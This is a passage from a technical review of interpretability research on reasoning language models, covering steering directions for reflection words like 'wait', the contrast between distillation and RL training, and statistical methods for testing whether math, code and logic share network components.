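*ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a related pattern in token entropy. In 50,456 pairs of consecutive steps from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, entropy averaged 0.73 in steps just before a reflection and 0.60 in other steps. The difference is only 0.38 standard deviations, so the two groups overlap a lot. Reflection is more likely when the model is uncertain, but uncertainty is far from determining it.

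### From math to other domains

If math, code and logic share a mechanism for doubt, a direction found in one should work in the others. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues computed a separate confidence direction from each dataset. Within each model, these directions had cosine similarities of at least 0.85 with each other. The table shows how much steering towards low confidence raised the probability of a backtracking word, in percentage points, using the most effective direction for each model.

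| Tested on | Olmo 3, direction from AIME | Qwen3, direction from AIME | Distilled, direction from GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | +42.3 | +49.1 | +41.8 |
| GSM8K | +40.6 | +46.3 | +52.5 |
| OMEGA | +46.4 | +44.9 | +46.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | +25.9 | +30.2 | +31.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | +25.2 | +41.1 | +30.0 |

The math directions worked on every dataset, though usually less well outside math. In Olmo 3, the direction computed from GPQA-Diamond, a science dataset, raised the probability on that dataset by only 8.5 points, compared with 25.9 for the direction from AIME, so the lack of a science-specific direction doesn't explain the gap. Math may provide clearer examples of high and low confidence.

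Commitment directions depended more on the dataset they came from. In Qwen3 and the distilled model, steering with the GSM8K direction slightly lowered the average probability of backtracking when it should have raised it. Researchers who tested only this direction might wrongly conclude that the datasets don't share a mechanism.

None of these datasets tests programming or logic puzzles. In the closest published test, Yan and colleagues took a reflection direction from GSM8K and applied it to HumanEval and to the formal logic questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They computed the direction from the first token of each paragraph, comparing paragraphs that contained a word such as "wait" with those that didn't, and steered only at those first tokens. The table shows the results of steering strongly against reflection.

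| Model | Change in tokens, GSM8K | Change in tokens, HumanEval | Change in tokens, formal logic | Change in accuracy, HumanEval | Change in accuracy, formal logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −48.5% | −22.0% | −32.9% | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −43.2% | −24.3% | −31.9% | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| QwQ-32B | −32.4% | −19.6% | −13.7% | +0.8 | +0.6 |

Steering half as strongly in the opposite direction made the answers longer in all three models, by 26% to 63% on HumanEval and 27% to 69% on formal logic. Because reversing the direction reverses the effect, steering is unlikely to be merely damaging the models, so the math direction does influence something in code and logic.

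That influence may not be specific to reflection. On HumanEval and formal logic, Yan and colleagues report only tokens and accuracy, not how often the model reflected. On GSM8K, they counted reflection tokens separately in two smaller models, and the same steering removed 75% to 85% of them but also 34% to 44% of the other tokens. So the token savings in code could come partly from briefer explanations. Counting the places where the model expresses doubt in the steered code and logic traces would settle this.

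Results from other subjects are similar. In *Reflection Steering* (2026), a direction learned from math also shortened answers on GPQA-Diamond without refitting. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) repeated its GSM8K steering analysis on medical exam questions in a 7B R1-style model, and the likelihood of reflection words again rose and fell with steering strength.

Words that express doubt can also transfer between domains. The base model in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) almost never backtracked on olympiad math problems. After supervised fine-tuning on puzzle traces alone, and before any reinforcement learning, it began using such words in its math traces.

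### Distilled models and RL-trained models

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training directly by measuring how much of a trained model's accuracy they could recover when they steered its base model. For each of nine pairs, they sorted sentences from the trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories and trained one steering vector per category in the base model. Both models then predicted each token. When their predictions differed, a classifier used the trained model's activity to choose a category and added that category's vector to the base model. Otherwise, the base model continued without steering.

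Steering recovered an average of about 76% of the accuracy gain for the four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, and about 11% for the four distilled models. On MATH-500, it raised the Qwen2.5-32B base model from 61.1% to 81.8% with an RL-trained partner that scored 95.8%, but only from 61.0% to 66.4% with a distilled partner that scored 97.5%. In two RL pairs, choosing the category at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and random vectors lowered accuracy below the base model's.

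Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation also changes the abilities. The contrast is strong, but the method may exaggerate it. The trained model marks every position where its prediction differs from the base model's, and the vectors were trained to reproduce its next tokens, so the base model gets more help than a list of categories suggests. The researchers tested only math, and they accept that better vectors might recover more from distilled models.

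The training histories limit what each steering study can say about RLVR:

| Study | Imitation only | Imitation, then RL | RL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | – | – |
| Troitskii and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | – | – |
| Yan and colleagues | Several R1-Distill models | QwQ-32B | – |
| Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Olmo 3 32B, Qwen3 32B | – |
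| Venhoff and colleagues | Four R1-Distill models | QwQ-32B | Four Open-Reasoner-Zero models |

The only models in the last column hardly ever write "wait". Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, found the word 4 times in 2.4 million tokens from Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B. The best evidence that reinforcement learning reuses the base model's abilities therefore comes from models that rarely use this forking token.

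Kou and colleagues tracked how often many open models wrote "wait" at different stages of training. In 18 reinforcement learning runs that began from base models that didn't write "wait", MATH-500 accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of them the word stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. Other openers on their list, such as "hmm" and "let me check", didn't take its place. But 13 of 14 such base models began to write "wait" after fine-tuning on reasoning traces. In OLMo-3 7B, the frequency of "wait" rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens during mid-training, a late stage of pretraining whose data included reasoning traces.

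When a base model already used "wait", the effect of reinforcement learning depended on the training recipe. The released OLMo-3 run raised the word's frequency from about 5 to 12.7 per 1,000 tokens, but the researchers' own version of GRPO did not raise it when started from the same model. In another experiment, they taught Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to write "wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 traces. After 400 steps of GRPO, the word did not appear in more than 3 million sampled tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

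A study of doubt at forking tokens should therefore start from a base model that already writes words like "wait" in math, code and logic. Most Qwen2.5 models rarely write "wait", so a study using them would have to rely mainly on other kinds of fork. The study should also count these words in the base model before training, because a later rise doesn't show that reinforcement learning introduced them.

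The comparison by Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues gives one hint that RLVR may affect the link between confidence and stopping. When Olmo 3 and Qwen3 proposed an answer, activity along the confidence direction correlated with whether they then stopped (0.49 and 0.64, respectively). In the distilled model, the correlation was zero. But the three models differ in much more than RLVR, and activity along the confidence direction predicted the probability of a backtracking word in all three.

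### Writing "wait" without checking

A direction can make "wait" more likely just by raising that word's logit. Suppose a model has just finished a correct step and gives "Wait" a probability of 2%. Adding 3 to the logit multiplies the word's odds by about 20 and raises its probability to 29%. This gives the model no new information about the step, and adding 3 after a mistake would multiply the odds by the same amount.

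Writing "wait" or "but" may lead the model to check its work, because it has learned what usually follows those words. But the check often changes nothing. In one trace from Yan and colleagues, a model works out that 9 eggs at \$2 each bring in \$18, writes "Wait, let me double-check my steps", repeats the same sums and gets \$18 again. Suppressing reflection in QwQ-32B shortened its GSM8K answers by about a third and lowered its accuracy by only 0.14 points. Some checks do help, since suppressing reflection in the same way lowered R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 3.8 points.

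In a more direct test, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues found that steering models towards low confidence made them write much more without making them much better at finding their mistakes. They took wrong answers that a model had proposed on problems it sometimes solved, and let it continue with and without steering. Olmo 3 reached the correct answer in 42 of 260 continuations without steering and 48 with it, and the gains in the other two models were just as small. Across all the mid-trace answer proposals they tested, the same kind of steering added about 2,500 tokens per continuation on average.

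Measuring whether "wait" responds to mistakes requires comparing text with and without one. Kou and colleagues took correct partial solutions, made copies with one arithmetic error, and recorded how often the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. If $H$ is the rate after an error and $F$ the rate without one, then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[z(H)+z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that the word distinguishes errors from correct steps better. A lower $c$ means that the model writes it more readily in both cases.

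In the OLMo-3 base model, "wait" followed 47.1% of errors and 19.9% of correct steps, which gives a $d'$ of 0.77. If the model had only become more inclined to write "wait", these rates might have risen to 66.5% and 36.5%, lowering $c$ by 0.5 and leaving $d'$ the same. After the released reinforcement learning run, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%. The model had become more inclined to write "wait", with $c$ falling from 0.46 to 0.01, and the word had become a better sign of an error, with $d'$ rising to 1.29. This result comes from a single training run and one kind of error. In OLMo-3 models that had supervised fine-tuning first, reinforcement learning changed $d'$ for revision words much less, raising it from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7B model and lowering it from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32B model.

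The same test could show what a steering direction does in each domain. It would need pairs of traces that differ only in one mistake, such as a loop that stops one step early or a second 7 in a Sudoku row. If the three domains share a way of detecting mistakes and a direction from math strengthens it, steering with that direction should raise $d'$ in code and logic. If only $c$ falls, the direction makes the model more inclined to write "wait" without making it better at detecting mistakes.

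## Measuring whether two domains use the same components

After scoring every component at matched sites, a researcher compares the list of scores for math with the list for code to see how similar they are. Each score is the component's strengthening, defined earlier as its effect in the RL-trained model minus its effect in the base model, averaged over the matched sites. The researcher should also compare the base-model effects on their own, since the two domains may have used the same head before RL training.

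Subtracting the same noisy base measurement from two trained models' measurements can make the effects of training look falsely similar. Suppose a researcher measures a math-trained model and a code-trained model at the same math sites, and training changed nothing in either. If the base measurement is too high for some head, that head's score comes out too low for both models. With equal noise in all three models, the two sets of scores would have a correlation of 0.5. Using separate halves of the sites for the two runs removes this problem.

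### Overlap and rank correlation

The usual method is to take the highest-scoring components in each domain and count how many are in both lists. If $A$ is the math list and $B$ the code list, the Jaccard index and the Dice coefficient are

$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},\qquad D=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}.$$

The Jaccard index and the Dice coefficient are both 0 when two lists share nothing and 1 when they are identical. Two lists of equal length that share half their members have a Jaccard index of 0.33 and a Dice coefficient of 0.5. Since $D=2J/(1+J)$, reporting both adds no information beyond reporting one. Both are misleading when the lists differ in length. If all 10 heads on the code list are among the 100 on the math list, the Jaccard index is only 0.10.

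Overlap doesn't measure the direction of an effect. If the researcher ranks heads by absolute value, a head that training strengthened in math and weakened in code can be on both lists. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which looks for attention heads used in both lying and flattering agreement, counts a head as shared only if it also pushes the residual stream in similar directions in both tasks.

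The way ties are broken can matter even more. In the comparison by Sheng and Fu described earlier, one of the two models had 75% of its weights held at zero. The Jaccard index for the models' top ten heads was 0.67 with a fixed rule for ties and 0.03 with random tie-breaking.

The length of the lists matters too. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* repeated its comparison of neurons with four cutoffs. I have added the overlap that chance would produce:

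| Neurons kept | Overlap within a domain | Overlap between domains | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

Between-domain overlap rises from 3.0% to 10.2% as the lists grow from the top 0.1% to the top 5%, but relative to chance it falls from 60 times to 4 times. A Jaccard index therefore means little unless it is reported with the list length and the chance level.

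Rank correlation needs no cutoff. If $d_k$ is the difference between component $k$'s ranks in the two domains and $n$ is the number of components, Spearman's correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

when there are no ties. Its weakness is that it gives every component equal weight, including the hundreds that do almost nothing. Suppose math and code have exactly the same top 46 heads out of 784, and the other 738 are in random order. The correlation is only about 0.17, although the lists of important heads are identical.

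An ordinary correlation of the scores has the opposite problem, because a few extreme heads can dominate it. Across the three scans in *CircuitLens*, the scores had a correlation of 0.9998, but the lists of selected heads had a Jaccard index of about 0.91. The outlying first-layer head mentioned earlier would raise the correlation regardless of the other heads' scores.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the 784 attention heads of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Suppose a researcher ranks the heads by strengthening at 1,000 math forks and again at 1,000 code forks, and keeps the top 46 each time. If the lists were unrelated, the expected number of shared heads would be

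$$\frac{K^2}{N}=\frac{46^2}{784}\approx2.7,$$

with a standard deviation of about 1.5. The researcher then repeats the comparison at low-entropy control sites, and also compares two separate sets of 1,000 math forks with each other:

| Comparison | Shared heads | Jaccard | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 2.7 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Math and code, control sites | 17 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Math and code, forks | 20 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
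| Two halves of the math forks | 30 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

Most of the overlap in heads between math and code is not specific to forks. The two domains share 20 heads at forking tokens, compared with fewer than three expected by chance, but they also share 17 at low-entropy tokens. The difference of three heads could easily be noise. Resampling whole problems and recounting the shared heads would show how much it varies.

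Two halves of the data from one domain share only 30 of 46 heads, so 30 is the ceiling for the overlap between math and code. The overlap of 20 heads at forks is $(20-2.7)/(30-2.7)$, or 63%, of the way from chance (2.7 heads) to this ceiling. Code needs its own split because its scores may be noisier than those for math, and control sites need one as well.

The counts don't show whether the 17 heads are among the 20. If 15 of them are, five of the 20 shared heads remain as candidates for a role at forks. A better method is to subtract each head's strengthening at control sites before ranking the heads and counting again. This requires a new ceiling, because subtracting one noisy number from another makes the lists less stable.

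With only three domains, subtracting each head's average over the domains artificially reduces the overlap between the lists. If a head's effects in math, code and logic were unrelated and equally variable, subtracting their mean would give each pair of domains a correlation of −0.5. *CASS* (2026), a study of merging models, ranked heads in a similar way, by how far their contribution to a task exceeded their overall average. It found low overlap between many pairs of tasks and moderate overlap between coding and mathematics.

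### Setting the chance level and the ceiling

The figure of 2.7 assumes that every head is equally likely to be on a list. Important heads often lie in the same layers, which raises the overlap expected by chance. If all the heads on both lists came from the same seven layers, there would be 196 heads to choose from, and the overlap expected by chance would be 10.8 heads. The study of lying and agreement therefore also tests its overlap against random draws made within each layer, and a fork study should do the same.

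Two selections can overlap heavily by chance. Sheng and Fu sorted the connections in a model into groups and compared the ten highest-scoring groups from repeated extractions. The Jaccard index was 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly above the 0.75 to 0.77 for random selections of the same size.

Ceilings also vary a lot between methods. Switching off one head at a time gave the stable lists in *CircuitLens*, but circuits from EAP-IG, the gradient method described earlier, can be much less stable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) extracted 330 circuits for one task in GPT-2 Small while varying several settings. Of the model's 32,491 connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, but only 7 appeared in more than 80% of them.

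The wording of a problem can change the circuit too. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different templates for the same task activated distinct circuits. It is therefore useful to compare two kinds of math problem, such as algebra and geometry. If they share no more heads than math and code do, the difference in heads between math and code is not specific to the change of domain.

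Splitting the sites measures only the noise from choosing sites. A claim about what math training does in general also needs a second training seed. The ceiling for agreement between domains is then the lower of two values: the agreement between site splits and the agreement between seeds.

If each domain has several kinds of problem, a researcher can test the grouping by shuffling the domain labels and recomputing the difference between within-domain and between-domain overlap. The comparison of 46 tasks used 10,000 shuffles. Small studies have too few possible groupings to produce a low p-value. Two kinds of problem in each of three domains allow only 15 distinct groupings, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.067. Three kinds in each allow 280 groupings and a p-value as low as 0.004.

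### Consistency and specificity

Two tasks' circuits can overlap because both tasks need the same specialised component, or because they share a component that almost every task needs. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, distinguished between these cases using five models and six tasks, including addition, true-or-false logic expressions, the names task described earlier and science questions.

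For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit $S$ contained the components that appeared in at least half of these individual circuits. If $C_i$ is the circuit for example $i$, consistency is

$$\text{Reuse}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

To measure specificity, they switched off each task's circuit and tested the model on every task. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after removing task $B$'s circuit. With $T$ tasks, the specificity gap for $A$ is

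$$\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

A gap of zero means that removing a task's own circuit does no more damage than removing another task's circuit.

With attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, the median reuse was 88.6%, but the average specificity gap was only 0.7 percentage points. With single neurons, the median reuse was 3.9% and the average gap was 29.4 points. The heads and blocks were thus largely the same across examples because the model uses them in general, while the neurons were more specific but changed from one example to the next.

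MLP blocks explain much of the low specificity. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, and 14 of these were MLP blocks, which make up only about 4% of the model's components. The other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start-of-text marker. Attention heads appeared mainly in the parts of the circuits that differed between tasks.

In Gemma 2 2B, the overlap was almost unavoidable because individual circuits contained an average of 23.7 of the model's 26 MLP blocks for addition and 22.2 for the names task. Any two such selections must share at least about 20 blocks. A study of forks should therefore compare heads with heads and blocks with blocks, and calculate a separate chance level for each.

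Removing the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's usually hurt other tasks about as much as the task they came from. Addition was the exception, because removing its components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. So attention heads were more task-specific in which circuits they appeared in, but this is weaker evidence that they do task-specific work.

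The scoring method also changed the circuits. For the same task, circuits from EAP-IG and a related method had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. Comparing a math circuit from one method with a code circuit from another would therefore make the domains look much more different than they are. Li and Subramani's tasks needed only short answers, and their models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the balance between consistency and specificity may differ in long reasoning traces.

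### Switching off one domain's components in another

Overlap is only indirect evidence because it comes from comparing lists of components. A more direct test is to find components in math, switch them off, and measure the effect at code forks. The natural measure of this effect is the change in the gap $G$ between words that introduce doubt and words that continue the reasoning.

Suppose switching off the math heads lowers $G$ at code forks by 0.90, switching off code's own heads lowers it by 1.10, and switching off random heads from the same layers lowers it by 0.10. Switching off the math heads then has most of the effect of switching off code's own heads. But if it also lowers $G$ by 0.85 at code sites where the model is only choosing between phrasings, hardly any of the effect is specific to forks. Repeating the test in the base model would show whether training increased the effect.

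*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* ran such a test on every pair of its tasks. Disrupting the top 0.1% of neurons for one task lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Its formal domain contains nine arithmetic tasks, four logic tasks and seven tasks on code and algorithms. The average within that domain includes both pairs of addition tasks and pairs of addition and code tasks, so on its own it does not show how much math and code share.

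The size of these effects depends heavily on how the researchers disrupted the neurons. Their main method inserted activity from a version of the problem with a different answer, which pushes the model toward a wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.9%, compared with 8.0% when they inserted average activity. The ratio of this effect to the effect on other domains was similar for both methods, at 12.2 and 13.3. Ratios are therefore safer than raw effects for comparing studies.

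*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the same idea to reasoning steps. It found logic heads using synthetic problems, then switched them off on two established sets of logic problems. Phi-4's accuracy fell to 35.0% and 41.0%, close to chance, and it fell less when layer-matched random heads were switched off instead. On general knowledge questions, removing the heads for a single reasoning role had about as little effect as removing random heads in Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B, but a larger effect in two other models. The same procedure can therefore find fairly specialised heads in one model and more general ones in another.

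### Transplanting activity between domains

Switching a component off shows only that the model needs it. Transplanting its activity can test whether it carries the same information in both domains. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama-3 base models the same sums as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. They ranked MLP neurons separately for each format, using problems the model got right, and kept the neurons that ranked highly in all three.

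They then looked for arithmetic problems that Llama-3-8B solved in one format and got wrong in another. While the model worked on the failed version, they replaced the shared neurons' activity at the last token with their activity from the successful version. With about 50 top neurons per layer from each format, replacing activity in the symbolic version with activity from code or word problems corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Replacing the activity of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

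Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures came from the state of a shared circuit, not from the use of different circuits. The results fit that conclusion, but a simpler possibility is that the transplant delivered a finished answer without repairing the calculation. The successful and failed versions had the same numbers and so the same answer. The transplant covered layers from 16 onwards, and a simple classifier could read the answer from the model's activity at layer 19 more than half the time. If it did deliver a finished answer, the transplant would still show that the formats use the same neurons to carry answers.

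Naganna and colleagues classified the shared neurons by the patterns they responded to, such as numbers in a certain range. On average, only 30.6% had exactly the same classification in all three formats, although the classifications overlapped considerably.

A transplant can succeed even when overlap is low. Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, studied tasks that move forwards or backwards around a cycle, such as finding the day two days after Wednesday. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they found small sets of neurons in one layer for seven kinds of cycle, including months, letters and clock positions. The sets had a median Jaccard index of only 0.122.

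In each test, the model worked on one task while the researchers switched off the neurons they had found for another. They then gave those neurons the activity they had during the other task. If $M_f$ is the normal margin in favour of the right answer, $M_a$ the margin with the neurons off and $M_p$ the margin after the transplant, the restored share is

$$R=\frac{M_p-M_a}{M_f-M_a}.$$

The transplant restored 0.651 more of the margin when both tasks required the same move, such as two steps forward, than when the moves differed. The 95% confidence interval was 0.474 to 0.838 over 42 ordered pairs of tasks.

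The researchers used only examples where switching off the other task's neurons had a measurable effect, so the model was already relying on those neurons to some extent. The small sets had left them out, so this result doesn't mean that separate circuits can exchange information. Only three of the seven sets still passed the sufficiency test on new prompts, which is another sign that the sets were incomplete. Two tasks can therefore share neurons even when the Jaccard index between their very short lists is low.

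*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives another reason to interpret low overlap cautiously. Circuits for a copying task changed with how common the words were, but the heads known to do the copying were concentrated in the part that all the circuits shared. Two lists of components can therefore differ mainly in minor components while the central ones are the same.

For forks, the researcher should transplant a difference between head outputs rather than a full output, because a head's full output in code also contains information about variable names and indentation. The researcher records the shared heads' outputs after a faulty loop and after the corrected loop, then subtracts the second from the first. Adding this difference to the same heads' outputs after a correct math step should make the model more likely to write "But".

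In the equation example, $G$ was −2.08 after the correct step and 2.14 after the mistake. If adding the code difference raises it from −2.08 to 0.03, the transplant reproduces half the effect of a real math mistake. The key control is a difference from a code site where the model splits into cases. If adding that difference raises $G$ by a fifth of the full effect, only 30 of the 50 percentage points are specific to doubt. A difference taken from another math problem gives an upper limit on the effect to expect from a transplant.

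### Fixing the test in advance

A study of this kind requires choosing a cutoff, layers, controls and pairs of domains, among other things. Trying several options and reporting the best would produce convincing results by chance. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) shows how to prevent this. Shan used integers, letters and four-digit binary strings, each with 16 items in a cycle, and operations such as moving to the next or previous item. Shan then transplanted the difference between two operations from one set of symbols to another in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

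Before seeing the confirmation data, Shan fixed a list of 36 possible transfers, the controls and the criteria for success. Shan used one part of the data to choose the layers and a separate part to confirm the results. If the model couldn't support a transfer because it failed the basic task, the transfer stayed on the list with a p-value of 1, since dropping it would have made the test easier. Holm's correction then required the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/36, the next below 0.05/35, and so on.

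Five transfers passed in the first part and three in the second, but only one passed in both. It moved the change from "next" to "previous" between integers and letters and recovered 55% of the full effect. Random changes of the same size recovered about 3%, but the difference for a wrong operation recovered 29%. About half of the apparent transfer was therefore not specific to the operation, which random controls alone would not have shown.

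A fork study could fix its list of tests in the same way. Five functions and six ordered pairs of domains give 30 tests, so the smallest p-value must be below 0.0017. The researcher should also fix the length of the component lists, the rule for ties, the scoring method and the smallest difference from the control sites that would count. The two parts of the data can be the traces for ranking components and the traces for measuring them, split as recommended earlier.

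The table shows how to interpret the main patterns, using math components and code forks as an example. It applies only if the ceiling is well above chance.

| Overlap between math and code | Switching off math components at code forks | Transplant from math to code | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the ceiling at forks, much lower at control sites | Reduces doubt about as much as switching off code's own components | Works about as well as a transplant from other code | The same components do the same thing |
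| Near the ceiling at forks, much lower at control sites | Has little effect, or the opposite effect | Produces doubt after mistakes that the model would otherwise miss | The same components are in different states |
| Near chance, even with longer lists | Has no more effect than switching off random components | Has no more effect than the wrong function | The components are different |
| Near chance with short lists | Reduces doubt | Works only when the function matches | The lists missed shared components |
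| As high at control sites as at forks | Affects all kinds of site | Works about equally well for any function | The components are general-purpose, and the question stays open |
| High for base-model effects, near chance for strengthening | Reduces doubt in both models, by no more after training | Works in both models | The domains shared components before RLVR, which did not strengthen them in both |

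## What has been found about shared components across domains

Some studies have found parts of a network that matter in more than one domain, and others have found what reinforcement learning changes inside a model. Together, these findings do not establish that RLVR strengthens reasoning components shared by math, code and logic. Training could instead be strengthening the components used to present answers properly and pick up cues from the prompt, which a model has to do in every domain.

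### From math to code with Integrated Policy Gradient

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, looked for the parts of a network that affect whether a whole answer is right. EAP-IG and similar methods explain one prediction at a time and need a quantity with a gradient. A checker's verdict has no gradient, since it is only 0 or 1. Integrated Policy Gradient (IPG) gets around this the way reinforcement learning does. The model samples several answers, and every token receives its answer's advantage. GRPO would then change the weights, but IPG leaves them alone and takes the gradient with respect to the model's internal activity:

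$$\mathrm{IPG}_i=\sum_{t}(h_{t,i}-h'_{t,i})\int_0^1\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial h_{t,i}}\log\pi\big(o_t\mid s_t;\,h'_t+\alpha(h_t-h'_t)\big)\,A_t\right]d\alpha.$$

Here $h_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th value in the residual stream at position $t$, and $h'_{t,i}$ is its baseline, set to zero. The probability that the model writes token $o_t$ after the text $s_t$ is $\pi$, and the token's advantage is $A_t$. As in EAP-IG, the integral averages the gradient at points between the baseline and the actual activation, using ten steps.

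Suppose one of these numbers is 2 at some position, and the log-probability of the token there rises by 0.1 for each unit the number increases from 0 to 2. The position adds 0.2 to the score if it is in a right answer with an advantage of +1, and subtracts 0.2 if it is in a wrong answer with an advantage of −1. The contributions of a number that makes every token more probable therefore cancel out, while a number that mainly makes tokens in right answers more probable gets a high score.

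The numbers that Li, Zhang and colleagues call neurons are coordinates of the residual stream, not neurons in an MLP block. Each is a sum of contributions from all the earlier heads and blocks, so a high score shows where useful information is but not which component put it there.

The researchers tested the selected neurons by multiplying their values by a factor such as 1.1 while the model generated text. The table shows how scaling neurons chosen on one dataset affected accuracy on another in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. Of the three comparison methods, one chose neurons by their activity, one chose them by their association with reasoning words, and one added a steering direction.

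| Chosen on | Tested on | Unchanged model | IPG | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | GSM8K | 82.41% | 84.08% | 83.39% |
| MATH-500 | HumanEval | 11.58% | 21.34% | 15.24% |
| HumanEval | CommonsenseQA | 21.14% | 22.72% | 20.96% |

The second row is the main evidence for sharing between math and code. When the researchers amplified neurons they had found using only math, the model solved 35 of HumanEval's 164 coding problems instead of 19. With the best competing method, it solved 25.

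The low starting score makes this gain hard to interpret. A model specialised in math may fail many programming tasks because it adds explanation around the program or writes it in the wrong format, and Yin and colleagues found that training on chat prompts raised HumanEval scores about as much as training on math. The comparison also doesn't include random neurons. On other benchmarks, amplifying random neurons raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 10.00% to 16.67% and GPQA-Diamond accuracy from 24.75% to 26.77%, so some of the HumanEval gain could occur whichever neurons are amplified.

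The last row is weak evidence because the unchanged model scored close to chance on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, and the gain was 1.58 points. The researchers also did not test neurons from code on math, which would show whether the transfer works in both directions.

An ablation gives better evidence that the method finds features important for math. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, which works like a crosscoder for one model, and set its highest-scoring features to zero. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 63.00% to 28.80%, a relative loss of 54%. The score on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, fell from 12.11 to 10.81, a relative loss of 11%. Setting random features to zero instead lowered MATH-500 accuracy only to 59.80%.

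Li, Zhang and colleagues also compared the neurons selected on different datasets. The Dice coefficient was 0.69 between two math datasets, GSM8K and MATH-500, and 0.50 between GSM8K and GPQA, a science dataset, while random selections gave 0.08 to 0.14. If chance is about 0.10, the overlap between math and science is $(0.50-0.10)/(0.69-0.10)$, or 68%, as far above chance as the overlap between the two math datasets. This is substantial, but none of the overlaps they describe involves code. The selection formula may also inflate the overlaps, because it multiplies each gradient by the neuron's value, so a neuron with large values in almost any text could rank highly on every dataset. Scoring neurons on text that involves no reasoning would provide the missing control.

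IPG's scores are only a rough guide to which neurons the model's accuracy depends on. The researchers switched off random groups of neurons and identified the 5% linked to the largest losses of accuracy. IPG's top 5% included only 30.5% of these neurons, though that is far more than the 6.4% expected from random selection.

IPG also adds up each neuron's effect over the whole answer, so it doesn't separate forking tokens from routine ones. Among the selected features, one was most active on "Therefore" and another during calculations such as "0.25 * 80". Because the study examined finished models, it can't show whether reinforcement learning strengthened any of these components.

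### Features that math training strengthens on other questions

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* compares models before and after training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 47,000 math problems. They trained a second copy of each by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's correct solutions to the same problems.

A crosscoder then described the middle layer of all three versions with one list of features. Separate crosscoders for each pair would not have allowed this, because feature 2026 in one has no connection to feature 2026 in another. The length of a feature's direction in each model shows how much the feature contributes there. If $d_k^{(m)}$ is the direction of feature $k$ in model $m$, the model attribution score is

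$$\mathrm{MAS}_m(k)=\frac{\lVert d_k^{(m)}\rVert_1}{\lVert d_k^{(\text{base})}\rVert_1+\lVert d_k^{(\text{SFT})}\rVert_1+\lVert d_k^{(\text{RL})}\rVert_1}.$$

A feature's score for each model is its length in that model divided by its total length across the three models. Lengths of 1, 1 and 2 therefore give scores of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and a feature that contributes equally to all three models scores one-third for each. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features that belonged mostly to the fine-tuned model. Reinforcement learning produced far fewer, which fits other evidence that it mainly reuses what the base model already has.

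To find features behind the improvement in other subjects, the researchers took five sets of science, medical and commonsense questions. From each, they kept only the questions that the RL-trained model got right and the base model got wrong. If $\mathcal G$ is this subset, the score of feature $k$ is its average rise in activation at the final token:

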